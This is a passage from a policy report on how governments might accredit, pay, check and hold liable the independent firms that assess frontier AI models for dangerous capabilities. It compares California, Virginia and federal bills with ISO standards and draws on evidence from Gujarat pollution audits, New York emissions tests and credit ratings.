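The testing firm might have defined acceptable biological risk as "no meaningful help to a novice". Its metric could have been the difference between how often volunteers complete a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and with an ordinary web search, with a target of no more than five percentage points. If its plan also covered cyberattacks and VITA found that part weak, VITA would have licensed the firm for biological risk only. The licence had to state which risks and market segments it covered, so a reader could tell what the firm's approval meant, which California's law does not guarantee.

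Virginia's design is weak in letting the applicant set the standard. VITA could license an IVO only if its plan would reduce a risk to an acceptable level, "including as defined by the metrics the applicant proposes". A second firm could propose a target of fifteen percentage points and attract developers that fail a target of five. VITA might refuse the laxer plan, but the bill set no acceptable level for VITA to compare it with. Hadfield and Clark wanted government to set the outcome and private regulators to find the means, whereas Virginia's bill would have had private bodies propose both.

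An IVO could also have updated its technical requirements, benchmarks and audit methods after licensing, and the bill did not require VITA to approve the changes. An IVO needs some freedom to do this when tests become outdated within months, but VITA might have ended up supervising a different plan from the one it had approved.

The two designs differ most over removal:

| California SB 813: what the agency's procedures must consider | Virginia SB 384 as introduced: when VITA must revoke |
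|---|---|
| Failure to adhere to appropriate standards | Failure to follow the plan, in a way that materially impairs the IVO's work |
| Material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or disclosures | A materially misleading or inaccurate plan |
| Conflicts of interest that impair independence | A material change that compromises independence from the AI industry |
| Inadequate documentation | |
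| Conduct that reasonably calls integrity, objectivity or competence into question | |
| Lapses in cybersecurity | |
| | Technological change that has made the IVO's methods obsolete |
| | Material harm, of the kind the IVO undertook to prevent, from a system it verified |

California's agency has discretion over revocation, but Virginia's would have had to revoke an IVO's licence once it found that any ground for revocation applied. It could first have let the IVO correct the problem if the public interest required it.

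California should copy Virginia's ground for removing an IVO whose methods are obsolete. An IVO can be honest, well staffed and faithful to its plan while using a test that no longer detects anything. None of California's six matters plainly covers that case, so the agency would have to treat it as a question of competence or of "appropriate standards".

The ground of material harm has more problems. It is the only one on either list based on results rather than conduct, which is what the advocates of regulatory markets wanted. But harm can occur even when an IVO has assessed the risk correctly. Suppose an IVO accepts a 1% yearly chance that a system will cause material harm, and correctly verifies twenty systems that sit exactly at that level. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes harm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, in the first year, and 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about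 45%, over three years. VITA would then have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had made no error and so had nothing to cure. An IVO would sensibly respond by defining its risks narrowly and taking few clients, neither of which helps the public. For catastrophes, the ground would come into play too late, removing a bad assessor only after the disaster. It would work better as a trigger for an investigation, like the complaints that can prompt an extraordinary visit under ISO/IEC 17011.

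### People, processes or firms

Both of these designs approve organisations. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares that approach with two others. A government could support certifying or registering individual assessors, as happens in medicine and law, or it could encourage certifying a particular process, such as a bias audit, regardless of who performs it.

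The roadmap favours certifying people first. It found that accrediting firms would be hard because the 524 companies in the market offer such varied services that general requirements for competence would be difficult to write, and there are few technical standards to accredit them against. Certifying processes looked no easier, because assessors often combine several for one client, best practice is still emerging, and a certificate could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. The roadmap also points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes six months to a year on average, by which time many AI models would be out of date.

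The government planned a consortium to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance profession. In its first year, the consortium was to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map the information that assessors need from their clients. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors.

Certifying individuals first has some advantages. A qualification stays with a person who changes employer, and it can cover the basics before anyone agrees on a full test protocol. But it would settle little about the firm of twenty, because a qualified biologist can work for a company with poor security or a financial stake in its client. An individual certificate would not reveal either problem, so a government that starts by certifying people will have to assess firms later.

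In Britain, UKAS, the national accreditation service, was already running a pilot to accredit firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. In September 2025 UKAS reported that it was observing assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including Schellman, were close to completing the process, and twelve more had applications in progress. The pilot could proceed because a standard for this kind of audit already existed.

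### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of a certifier

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules for these certifiers, and an accreditor can use it as a checklist. An auditor needs education or training at university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI systems. The auditor must also have completed at least 24 hours of relevant training and, within the last five years, at least ten days of auditing or three audits of management systems. Each member of the team must know something about AI. The team as a whole must understand data science, machine learning, risk assessment and bias, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the client's management system that failed.

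To keep certifiers independent, ISO bars them from advising their certification clients on AI management systems, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits under any name. Certifiers also may not outsource certification work, and must hold insurance or an equivalent in proportion to their clients' turnover.

The rule on confidential material deserves copying in schemes that test models. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit adequately without the material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. This rule would give an assessor grounds to refuse when a developer offers only half the files and sets a tight deadline.

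None of this makes the certificate informative about a model's dangerous capabilities. A team could meet all the experience and knowledge requirements even if no member had ever tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. One year of work related to AI systems might have been spent on fraud detection. Even a team with relevant experience would be auditing the developer's arrangements, and a developer with excellent records can still train a model that is very good at designing pathogens.

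ISO requires the management certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the holder to label products, processes or services, so a developer can't put the mark on a model. ISO allows product certification under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, in which the management certificate would count as one piece of evidence. For dangerous capabilities, the hard part would be agreeing on what other evidence to require.

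### Is accreditation premature?

Business groups think that governments have started too early. In August 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee summarised their objections to AB 1405, then still a bill to enrol auditors. A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because comprehensive standards, qualified auditors and clear oversight did not yet exist. The coalition predicted costly and inconsistent audits that would damage trust in auditing. It also complained that the bill lacked meaningful professional requirements, which is somewhat inconsistent with its claim that the standards did not yet exist.

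Part of this objection no longer applies, because the coalition was attacking what it saw as a compulsory auditing regime, and the laws California enacted do not compel anyone to buy an audit. But the factual premise is sound, and people with other interests share it. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called the shortage of agreed technical standards a barrier to assurance, perhaps especially for large general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop such models, reported that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that assessors often design their studies differently. Two accredited firms acting in good faith could therefore test the same model and reach different results.

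The Center for Democracy and Technology is more worried about bad design than bad timing. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of assessors could miss the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Accrediting every auditor in New York would not have fixed this, because the problem was what the law required them to examine.

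The reply to the Chamber is that standards grow out of practice, so waiting for them may mean waiting forever. With ISO/IEC 42001, for example, ANAB approved Schellman before ISO had published its rules for such certifiers. Even those rules allow for a shortage of experienced people. A team leader must normally have taken part in three AI management audits under an experienced auditor, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough. UKAS also told applicants to its pilot that they would help to shape how accreditation applies to AI. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly borrows its template for an assurance report from more mature kinds of assurance.

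This reply is only half convincing. Certifiers of AI management systems could build on decades of auditing quality and security systems, but nobody has a comparable body of work on how to show that a model cannot help a terrorist. And when applicants help write the rules, those rules may come to describe what they already sell. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors and saw a giant loophole in the White House accord. The question is fair, but Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain if governments insist on accreditation.

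Delay also carries risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed. A government has less freedom to wait when accrediting assessors, because audits will go ahead under the White House deadline with or without an accreditor, and without one nobody will collect evidence about which assessors audit well.

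An agency should probably accredit assessors early, but only for named tests. It can already check whether an assessor protects secrets, discloses its conflicts, employs people with relevant experience and follows its own published protocol. It cannot yet certify that the protocol would detect every dangerous model, and the certificate should say so. The Chamber's objection is strong against designating a firm as a general judge of AI risk, which SB 813 permits, but much weaker against a designation limited to named tests, with a published description of what those tests can miss.

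### The accreditor's own capacity

Even narrow accreditation takes skilled people. ISO requires an accreditor to have enough competent staff for all its schemes, and to observe each of its own assessors at work at least every three years unless other evidence shows that they remain competent. The Schwartz Reisman Institute advised governments in 2024 to invest in staff who understand conformity assessment. Governments would also need people who understand frontier models, and developers are eager to hire those people too.

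California's estimates suggest that even keeping a list of auditors is expensive. The Government Operations Agency told the Senate that AB 1405, in its July 2025 version, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, though later amendments may have changed that. The money would pay for an enrolment website, a channel for complaints about auditors, data management and some enforcement, but not for testing auditors' skill. The bill allowed fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If fifty auditors enrolled and their fees covered the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a Big Four firm could easily afford but which might put a firm of twenty people out of business. SB 813 gives the same agency the harder job of judging methods, yet it appropriates no money and provides for no fees.

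Virginia's bill would have charged application and renewal fees to cover VITA's costs, including audits of IVOs. It relied for expertise on an advisory council of up to twelve members, all qualified to judge IVOs' plans. Members could not have worked for AI developers or owned shares in them, and could not have joined an AI firm or IVO for a year after leaving the council. The bill listed the council's compensation among the uses of the fees, but also provided that members would serve unpaid. Few leading experts seem likely to accept those terms.

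The July text of the FRONTIER Act creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one line of its definitions, to be filled by the Secretary of Commerce. It does not establish an office, authorises no budget, gives no special power to hire technical staff and allows only limited fees. Yet the same 180-day deadline covers the IVO rules, minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and confidential channels for reporting incidents. The earlier Great American AI Act draft gave much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and authority to pay experts above the normal federal scale.

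Congress could restore the money in a later text, and some members have been trying to fund the centre separately. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the centre, so that money would not reach the Under Secretary.

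Putting the centre in charge would raise a different problem, because it tests models itself and ISO/IEC 17011 forbids an accreditor to provide the services it accredits. The reason for the rule is partly commercial, which matters less for a government body that doesn't compete for clients. Still, an agency that prefers its own tests may be slow to approve a firm with better ones. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Under the same ISO rule, that body could set standards and run tests, but it could not also accredit rival testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators. Developers would then not control accreditation,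 but the clearinghouse would need the same scarce experts.

### What happens to certificates when an assessor goes

If the accreditor withdraws the testing firm's accreditation after the firm has reported on nine models, the firm must stop referring to the accreditation and tell affected clients, without undue delay, about the withdrawal and its consequences. The accreditor publishes the date and scope of the withdrawal. ISO/IEC 17011 does not itself cancel the nine reports, which are the firm's own statements, so readers have to decide how far to believe them.

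When a firm loses its accreditation, how far readers should still trust its earlier reports depends on the reason. If the firm hid a financial interest in a developer, every report on that developer is suspect. If its methods had become obsolete, an early report may have been right about the model it covered, while a recent one may have missed something a better test would find. If the firm only stopped paying its fees, its reports are as reliable as before. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the withdrawal notice gives no reason, so an AI accreditor should publish its reasons and name the assessments that someone else should repeat.

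The American designs do not settle what happens to an assessor's past audits after it is removed. SB 813 has no rule on audits by an IVO that later loses its designation, and its provision on audits in lawsuits does not address whether the auditor still holds the designation. A developer could therefore still present the old report in court, and its opponent could point to the removal. Virginia's bill did not cover the systems that a removed IVO had verified. It did require each IVO to list the systems it verified in its annual report and keep the records for ten years, which would at least have helped a successor.

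When few firms can do the work, an agency will hesitate to remove one because its clients would have to wait for the others. Partial suspension eases the problem a little, since the agency can stop a firm from testing for biological risk, for example, while letting it continue other work. Agencies could also require each assessor to keep its files in a form that another assessor can take over. That requirement would be much easier to include in the original agreement than to negotiate with a firm that has just lost its accreditation.

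## What keeps an assessor honest when the developer pays?

Even if an agency approves a competent firm, inspects it and threatens to remove it, the firm may still write reports that please its clients, because the clients decide whether it gets more work. Suppose a developer chooses the twenty-person testing firm from the previous section to check a new model for biological risk, and negotiates the fee. If the testers find a danger, the developer may have to delay a launch worth far more than the fee. The developer can influence assessors without bribing them or even complaining, because it can hire a different firm for the next model, and other assessors will notice what kind of firm gets hired.

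The testers can keep the client without lying, by stopping their search once the obvious prompts fail or by treating an ambiguous result as a pass. A rival assessor increases the pressure to do this because the developer can switch.

Economists have measured this effect in other industries, and the best evidence comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a scheme under which highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. This was in effect an accreditation scheme, and on paper it had plenty of safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A team could audit at most fifteen plants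 a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

The audits were nevertheless close to useless. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the readings they reported.

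Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy together with the regulator. They took all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, and for two years put a randomly chosen half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
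- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

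Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants still under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

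The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some remained, as 39% of the particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Plants also polluted less, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The difference in average pollution also partly reflects a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

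The most important result for accreditation concerns the firms that worked under both sets of rules at once (fifteen in the second year). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the pool paid it than when the plant did. An accreditor inspecting that firm would have found the same staff, degrees and equipment in both cases. The accreditor could not have predicted from the firm alone whether its next report would be honest, because that depended on who had hired it and who might check.

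The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some weaker evidence on the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking any measurements.

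They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, and warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### When assessors compete

New York State's vehicle-emissions tests show the risk of letting clients choose their tester, even when the government fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 licensed facilities, mostly garages, between 2007 and 2010. The fee was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most garages could earn far more from servicing and repairs, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

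Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor led garages to pass roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages in their first year responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby.

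The researchers did not control where garages opened, so they can't rule out every other explanation. But another of their results supports the view that garages were cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators, and the car must be driven for some time to restore them. The rules allowed cars built before 2001 to take the test with two indicators unset and newer cars with only one, which made this trick much harder on the newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had little effect on those for the newer ones.

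This is fairly hopeful for AI, since it suggests that a test with little room for manipulation can stay reliable even in a market with bad incentives. But current tests for dangerous capabilities leave a lot of room for it, because the tester decides how many prompts to try, how much expert help to use and when to give up.

The evidence from credit ratings is more disputed. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, and for decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew from under a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to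 bond prices and worse at predicting default. In one analysis, companies with a poor ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good one where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that a rating agency stays accurate to protect its reputation, which brings in future profits. Competition reduces those profits, so the agency has less to lose by inflating a rating today.

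But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Research on government bonds is mixed too. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, the two big agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller rival, gained it. Relying heavily on the credit-rating case alone would be unwise.

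Reputation will probably discipline assessors less in AI than in either industry. Companies default often enough for investors to compare rating agencies' records eventually, but AI catastrophes are too rare for assessors to be compared this way. Fathom and other supporters of IVOs hope for a competitive market of assessors. New York's experience suggests that competing for developers' business would make assessors more lenient, especially the new entrants that such a market needs. Competition would be much safer if assessors had to impress the authority that assigns the work.

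### What the AI rules take from Gujarat

California's SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the developer it assesses "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that tie payment to the results. The ban stops a developer from paying a bonus for a pass, but not from rewarding one with the next contract, which was the reward that mattered in Gujarat and New York. A market rate doesn't guarantee proper work either. In Gujarat the market rate was 24,000 rupees, which didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

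The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has the same rule on fees for the yearly compliance audit. It also forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other". The bill doesn't define that phrase, which clearly covers shareholdings but can't cover every commercial tie, or it would forbid the audit contract itself. It is unclear whether the phrase covers a large consulting contract. This matters because an accounting firm that earns far more from advising a developer than from auditing it is in much the same position as a garage that tests a car for $11 and hopes to repair it for years.

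For the licensed IVOs that would assess the largest developers, the bill left most conflict-of-interest rules to the new Under Secretary of Commerce. These rules would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. An IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad one. This rule is good but not enough by itself, because Gujarat's auditors also filed their reports with the regulator.

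The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This is the closest any of the American laws and bills comes to a back-check, but it would happen only when an official thought it necessary. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors knew that a fixed share of their readings would be repeated, but not which ones.

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which objects that AI safety claims still depend on developers' own tests or on assessors that developers select. Its proposed federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary.

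| Part of the Gujarat reform | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Clearinghouse proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the client picks the assessor | No | No | Yes |
| A central pool pays | No, the client pays market rates | No | Yes, from opt-in industry fees |
| Independent checkers routinely repeat the work | Not required | No, but an official may order a repeat | Not among its four main recommendations |
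| Accurate work earns more | No | No | Not among its four main recommendations |

The two legislative schemes thus leave out the changes that accompanied honest reporting in Gujarat. Their bans on result-based fees and financial interests are worth having, but there is no comparable evidence that such bans work on their own.

Developers would opt in to the clearinghouse, so those that expected a bad report would have good reason to stay out. About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat study submitted no audit report in a given year, even though they risked closure, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants under the old rules were among them. Congress could fix this by making participation compulsory for the largest developers, which the FRONTIER Act already singles out.

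Politics could also distort the assignments. The Federation of American Scientists itself worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and a federal clearinghouse that hands out valuable contracts would be an obvious target for that influence. A public random draw among qualified assessors would leave officials little influence over who gets each contract.

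Even without a clearinghouse, California's agency could probably require IVOs to accept back-checks as a condition of designation, though SB 813 gives it no money to pay for them.

### A market with few developers and few assessors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. There are probably only a handful of large AI developers. Suppose there are five, with three licensed IVOs, one of which has a conflict of interest with the developer being assessed. The assessor is then drawn from the other two, and the developer can build relationships with both in advance. Random assignment would still stop the developer from dismissing an assessor after a bad report, which is probably the more important protection.

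Back-checks also deter less when an assessor writes few reports. A Gujarat auditor with ten plants made thirty visits a year. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the auditor would have about a 0.1% chance (0.8³⁰) of escaping one all year. At the same rate, an IVO that wrote four reports over two years would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). The authority can fix this by checking part of every report, since there are so few.

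Repeating an AI test is in some ways easier than repeating a pollution reading. A chimney's smoke changes between visits, but a developer can save the exact version of the model the assessor tested and give it to a second team. Interpreting a disagreement is harder. Gujarat's colleges and auditors used the same equipment and procedures, so a large and persistent gap pointed to carelessness or dishonesty. But two honest AI teams may disagree because one is better at drawing out dangerous behaviour.

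That makes the Gujarat bonus risky to copy. If assessors earned more for agreeing with the back-check, a team that found a danger everyone else had missed would lose money. An authority could instead reward assessors for finding abilities that a developer had deliberately hidden in a test model, or dangers that a second team later confirmed.

Assessors also need time to learn how a frontier developer works, and replacing them every year would waste much of that time. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. An authority might give an IVO a single, non-renewable term of several years with a developer. The IVO would learn the developer's work well, and the developer could not reward it with another term. The developer could still offer jobs to the IVO's best testers, which neither random assignment nor central payment would prevent.

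The fall in pollution will be harder to reproduce than the improvement in honesty. Plants cleaned up because an accurate report could get their electricity cut off. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an IVO's finding could lead to an order suspending a model, so developers would have a similar reason to respond. California's law does not penalize a developer for an unfavorable IVO report. Honest assessment there would inform customers and courts but might not change what a developer does.

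### Controlling what the assessor sees

A developer that cannot choose or dismiss its assessor can still influence the result by controlling what evidence the assessor sees. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Some garages in the United States have passed dirty cars by testing a clean car of the same model instead. AI developers could similarly give the assessor a version of a model with stronger safeguards than the version they later release or use in-house.

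Less blatant limits can matter as much. A developer might give our testing firm ten days with a model whose filters block most questions about biology. If the firm reports that the model gave a novice no meaningful help, that may be true, but it is mainly a finding about the filters. Readers learn little from it about what would happen if someone removed or evaded them.

The July FRONTIER Act dealt with this better for IVOs than for compliance auditors. Both would have a right of access to the developer's records and staff, but an IVO would also have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. The developer's security rules for IVOs would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

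A developer could put much heavier restrictions on a compliance auditor, such as requiring it to read documents on the developer's premises and forbidding copying or even note-taking. Some secrecy is justified, because a leak of a model's internal details could be dangerous. But an auditor who leaves without notes cannot easily defend an unwelcome finding later, and nobody else can check whether the audit was careful. The bill would have the developer, not the auditor, keep the full audit report. IVOs, by contrast, would have to keep their reports and supporting material for at least five years.

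The enacted California law gives an IVO no right of access, so the contract determines what the IVO may examine. A firm that needs the developer's business is in a weak position to demand more. California's agency could help by requiring every IVO report to list what the assessor asked for and did not get. Developers would then have to consider how a refusal would look, and honest assessors could cite the requirement when negotiating access. The agency should also require the IVO to identify the exact model version it tested and state whether the developer has released that version.

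### Should victims be able to sue the assessor?

The threat of a lawsuit might keep an assessor careful even when its client wants leniency. The July FRONTIER Act would have removed most of that threat. If a catastrophic risk materialised from a model that a licensed IVO had assessed, only people who suffered serious physical injury, or representatives of the injured or dead, could have sued the IVO for the resulting loss in state or federal court, and only over "willful misconduct".

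Even that claim would be very hard to win. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The IVO could first ask the court to dismiss the case, and the victim could not demand its internal documents until the court had ruled on that request or the chance to make it had passed. An IVO that had followed its statutory duties and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

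The exception covers only death and serious injury. Suppose an IVO invents test results for a model, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property without hurting anyone. The owners could not recover anything from the IVO, even if they proved the fraud. The immunity also seems to apply only when harm passes the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An IVO might therefore face an ordinary negligence claim if a model killed ten people but be immune if it killed a hundred.

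There is a reasonable case for protecting assessors from some liability. A firm of twenty could never pay a billion-dollar judgment, and insurers have no record of past losses to help them price the risk. Without insurance, small specialists might stay out and leave the work to a few large firms, or to nobody. If fear of lawsuits kept every applicant away, the bill's requirement to hire an IVO would never take effect. Unlimited liability also deters carelessness less than it appears to, because once a possible judgment is large enough to bankrupt a firm, a larger one gives it no further reason to be careful. An assessor afraid of lawsuits might also qualify its reports so heavily that nobody could use them.

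The argument against immunity is that it removes one pressure towards care and leaves the pressure towards leniency in place. The developer would still choose the IVO and could still replace it. An immune IVO would mainly fear losing its licence. The bill would require the licence to be revoked if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That is a serious threat, but the government might hesitate to carry it out if it had very few IVOs. The bill's section on IVOs forbids them from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but it sets fines only for developers, of up to $1 million per violation per day. Lawsuits can also reveal how an assessment went wrong. In Europe, for example, women with defective breast implants sued the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system.

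It is reasonable to protect IVOs from ruin, but the July bill protects them far more than that requires. Congress could cap an IVO's liability at a sum that insurers would cover, and require it to carry that much insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check how carefully the IVO works. Any protection should end where the IVO has faked a result or concealed a financial tie to the developer, whether the victims lost relatives or property. A cap would also be easier to justify if an authority assigned IVOs to developers and routinely checked their work, because deterrence would then depend less on lawsuits.

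SB 813 gives IVOs no such immunity, so a firm working in both systems could face ordinary claims over a California assessment and almost none over a federal one. The immunity proposed in July is not law, and the revision that Representative Trahan announced in November may change it. The federal bill also leaves unclear whether the immunity covers the small specialists that an IVO hires as subcontractors, because its immunity clause mentions only the IVO.

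## Why would an AI developer volunteer to be assessed?

SB 813 sets up a way to approve assessors but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one, so California's scheme depends on volunteers. A developer that volunteers pays a fee, gives up staff time, shows secrets to outsiders and risks an unwelcome finding. In return it might hope for protection in court, easier sales, insurance, a better reputation or lighter regulation. These incentives have rarely been measured directly for AI developers, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

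| Incentive | Frontier developer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Protection in court | Weak under SB 813 as enacted, strong under its 2025 text | Weak |
| Government and corporate purchasing | Moderate, and strong if governments made assessment a condition | Strong when a large customer asks |
| Insurance | Weak | Moderate |
| Reputation | Moderate | Weak |
| Avoiding stricter rules | Moderate but falling | Almost none |

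### SB 813's shrinking legal shield

On 26 March 2025 Senator McNerney rewrote SB 813, previously an unrelated bill, as an AI bill. Its main attraction for developers was an affirmative defence, which can free a defendant from liability even if the injured person proves the rest of the case. A developer could use the defence if an approved assessor had certified the model and the certificate was in force at the time of the injury. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Later versions of the bill weakened the defence, then removed it, and finally replaced it with something much smaller.

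| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over injury or damage |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified model's developer took reasonable care, unless contrary evidence overcomes the presumption |
| January 2026 | None |
| July 2026 and the enacted law | An audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive |

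The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that April, described the first version as "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer, because neither intended the death. The state could remove the assessor's designation, but that would not compensate the family.

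The committee also thought the defence would discourage companies from looking for dangers in certified models. A company that investigated and found one might later appear to have caused harm on purpose, while a company that never looked would be protected. Developers would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, also had an interest in the outcome. It hoped to become an approved assessor and told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify.

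Other opponents pointed out that the shield would protect a developer even after the Attorney General had begun to remove the assessor that certified its product. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute gave the example of a certified armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The coalition wanted the law to simply require regulation, as it does for other dangerous products.

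Supporters replied that the bill's assessors would certify "heightened care", which is more than the reasonable care that ordinary negligence law requires. On this argument, fewer people should be injured, though those who were would give up some compensation. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the arrangement would create "less risk than the industry standard", though it would not remove all risk. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that legal clarity would help people trust and adopt AI, and that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency.

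That bargain could be worthwhile if assessors reliably recognised heightened care. Under the bill, though, developers would have chosen and paid their assessors, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who passed factories that polluted too much. The committee's objection therefore seems the stronger argument, at least against a complete defence.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, which protected only developers. The presumption would probably have helped them very little. In a negligence case the injured person must already prove that the defendant was careless. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it, and a plaintiff with a serious case would have such evidence. The committee worried that the presumption would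 make trials longer and more complex. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025.

When the bill returned in January 2026, the official digest in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* contained no liability provision. The trade association TechNet, which had also opposed the 2025 version, was right on one point when it complained that the bill now "lacks clear incentives", a complaint reported in a Senate analysis available through CalMatters.

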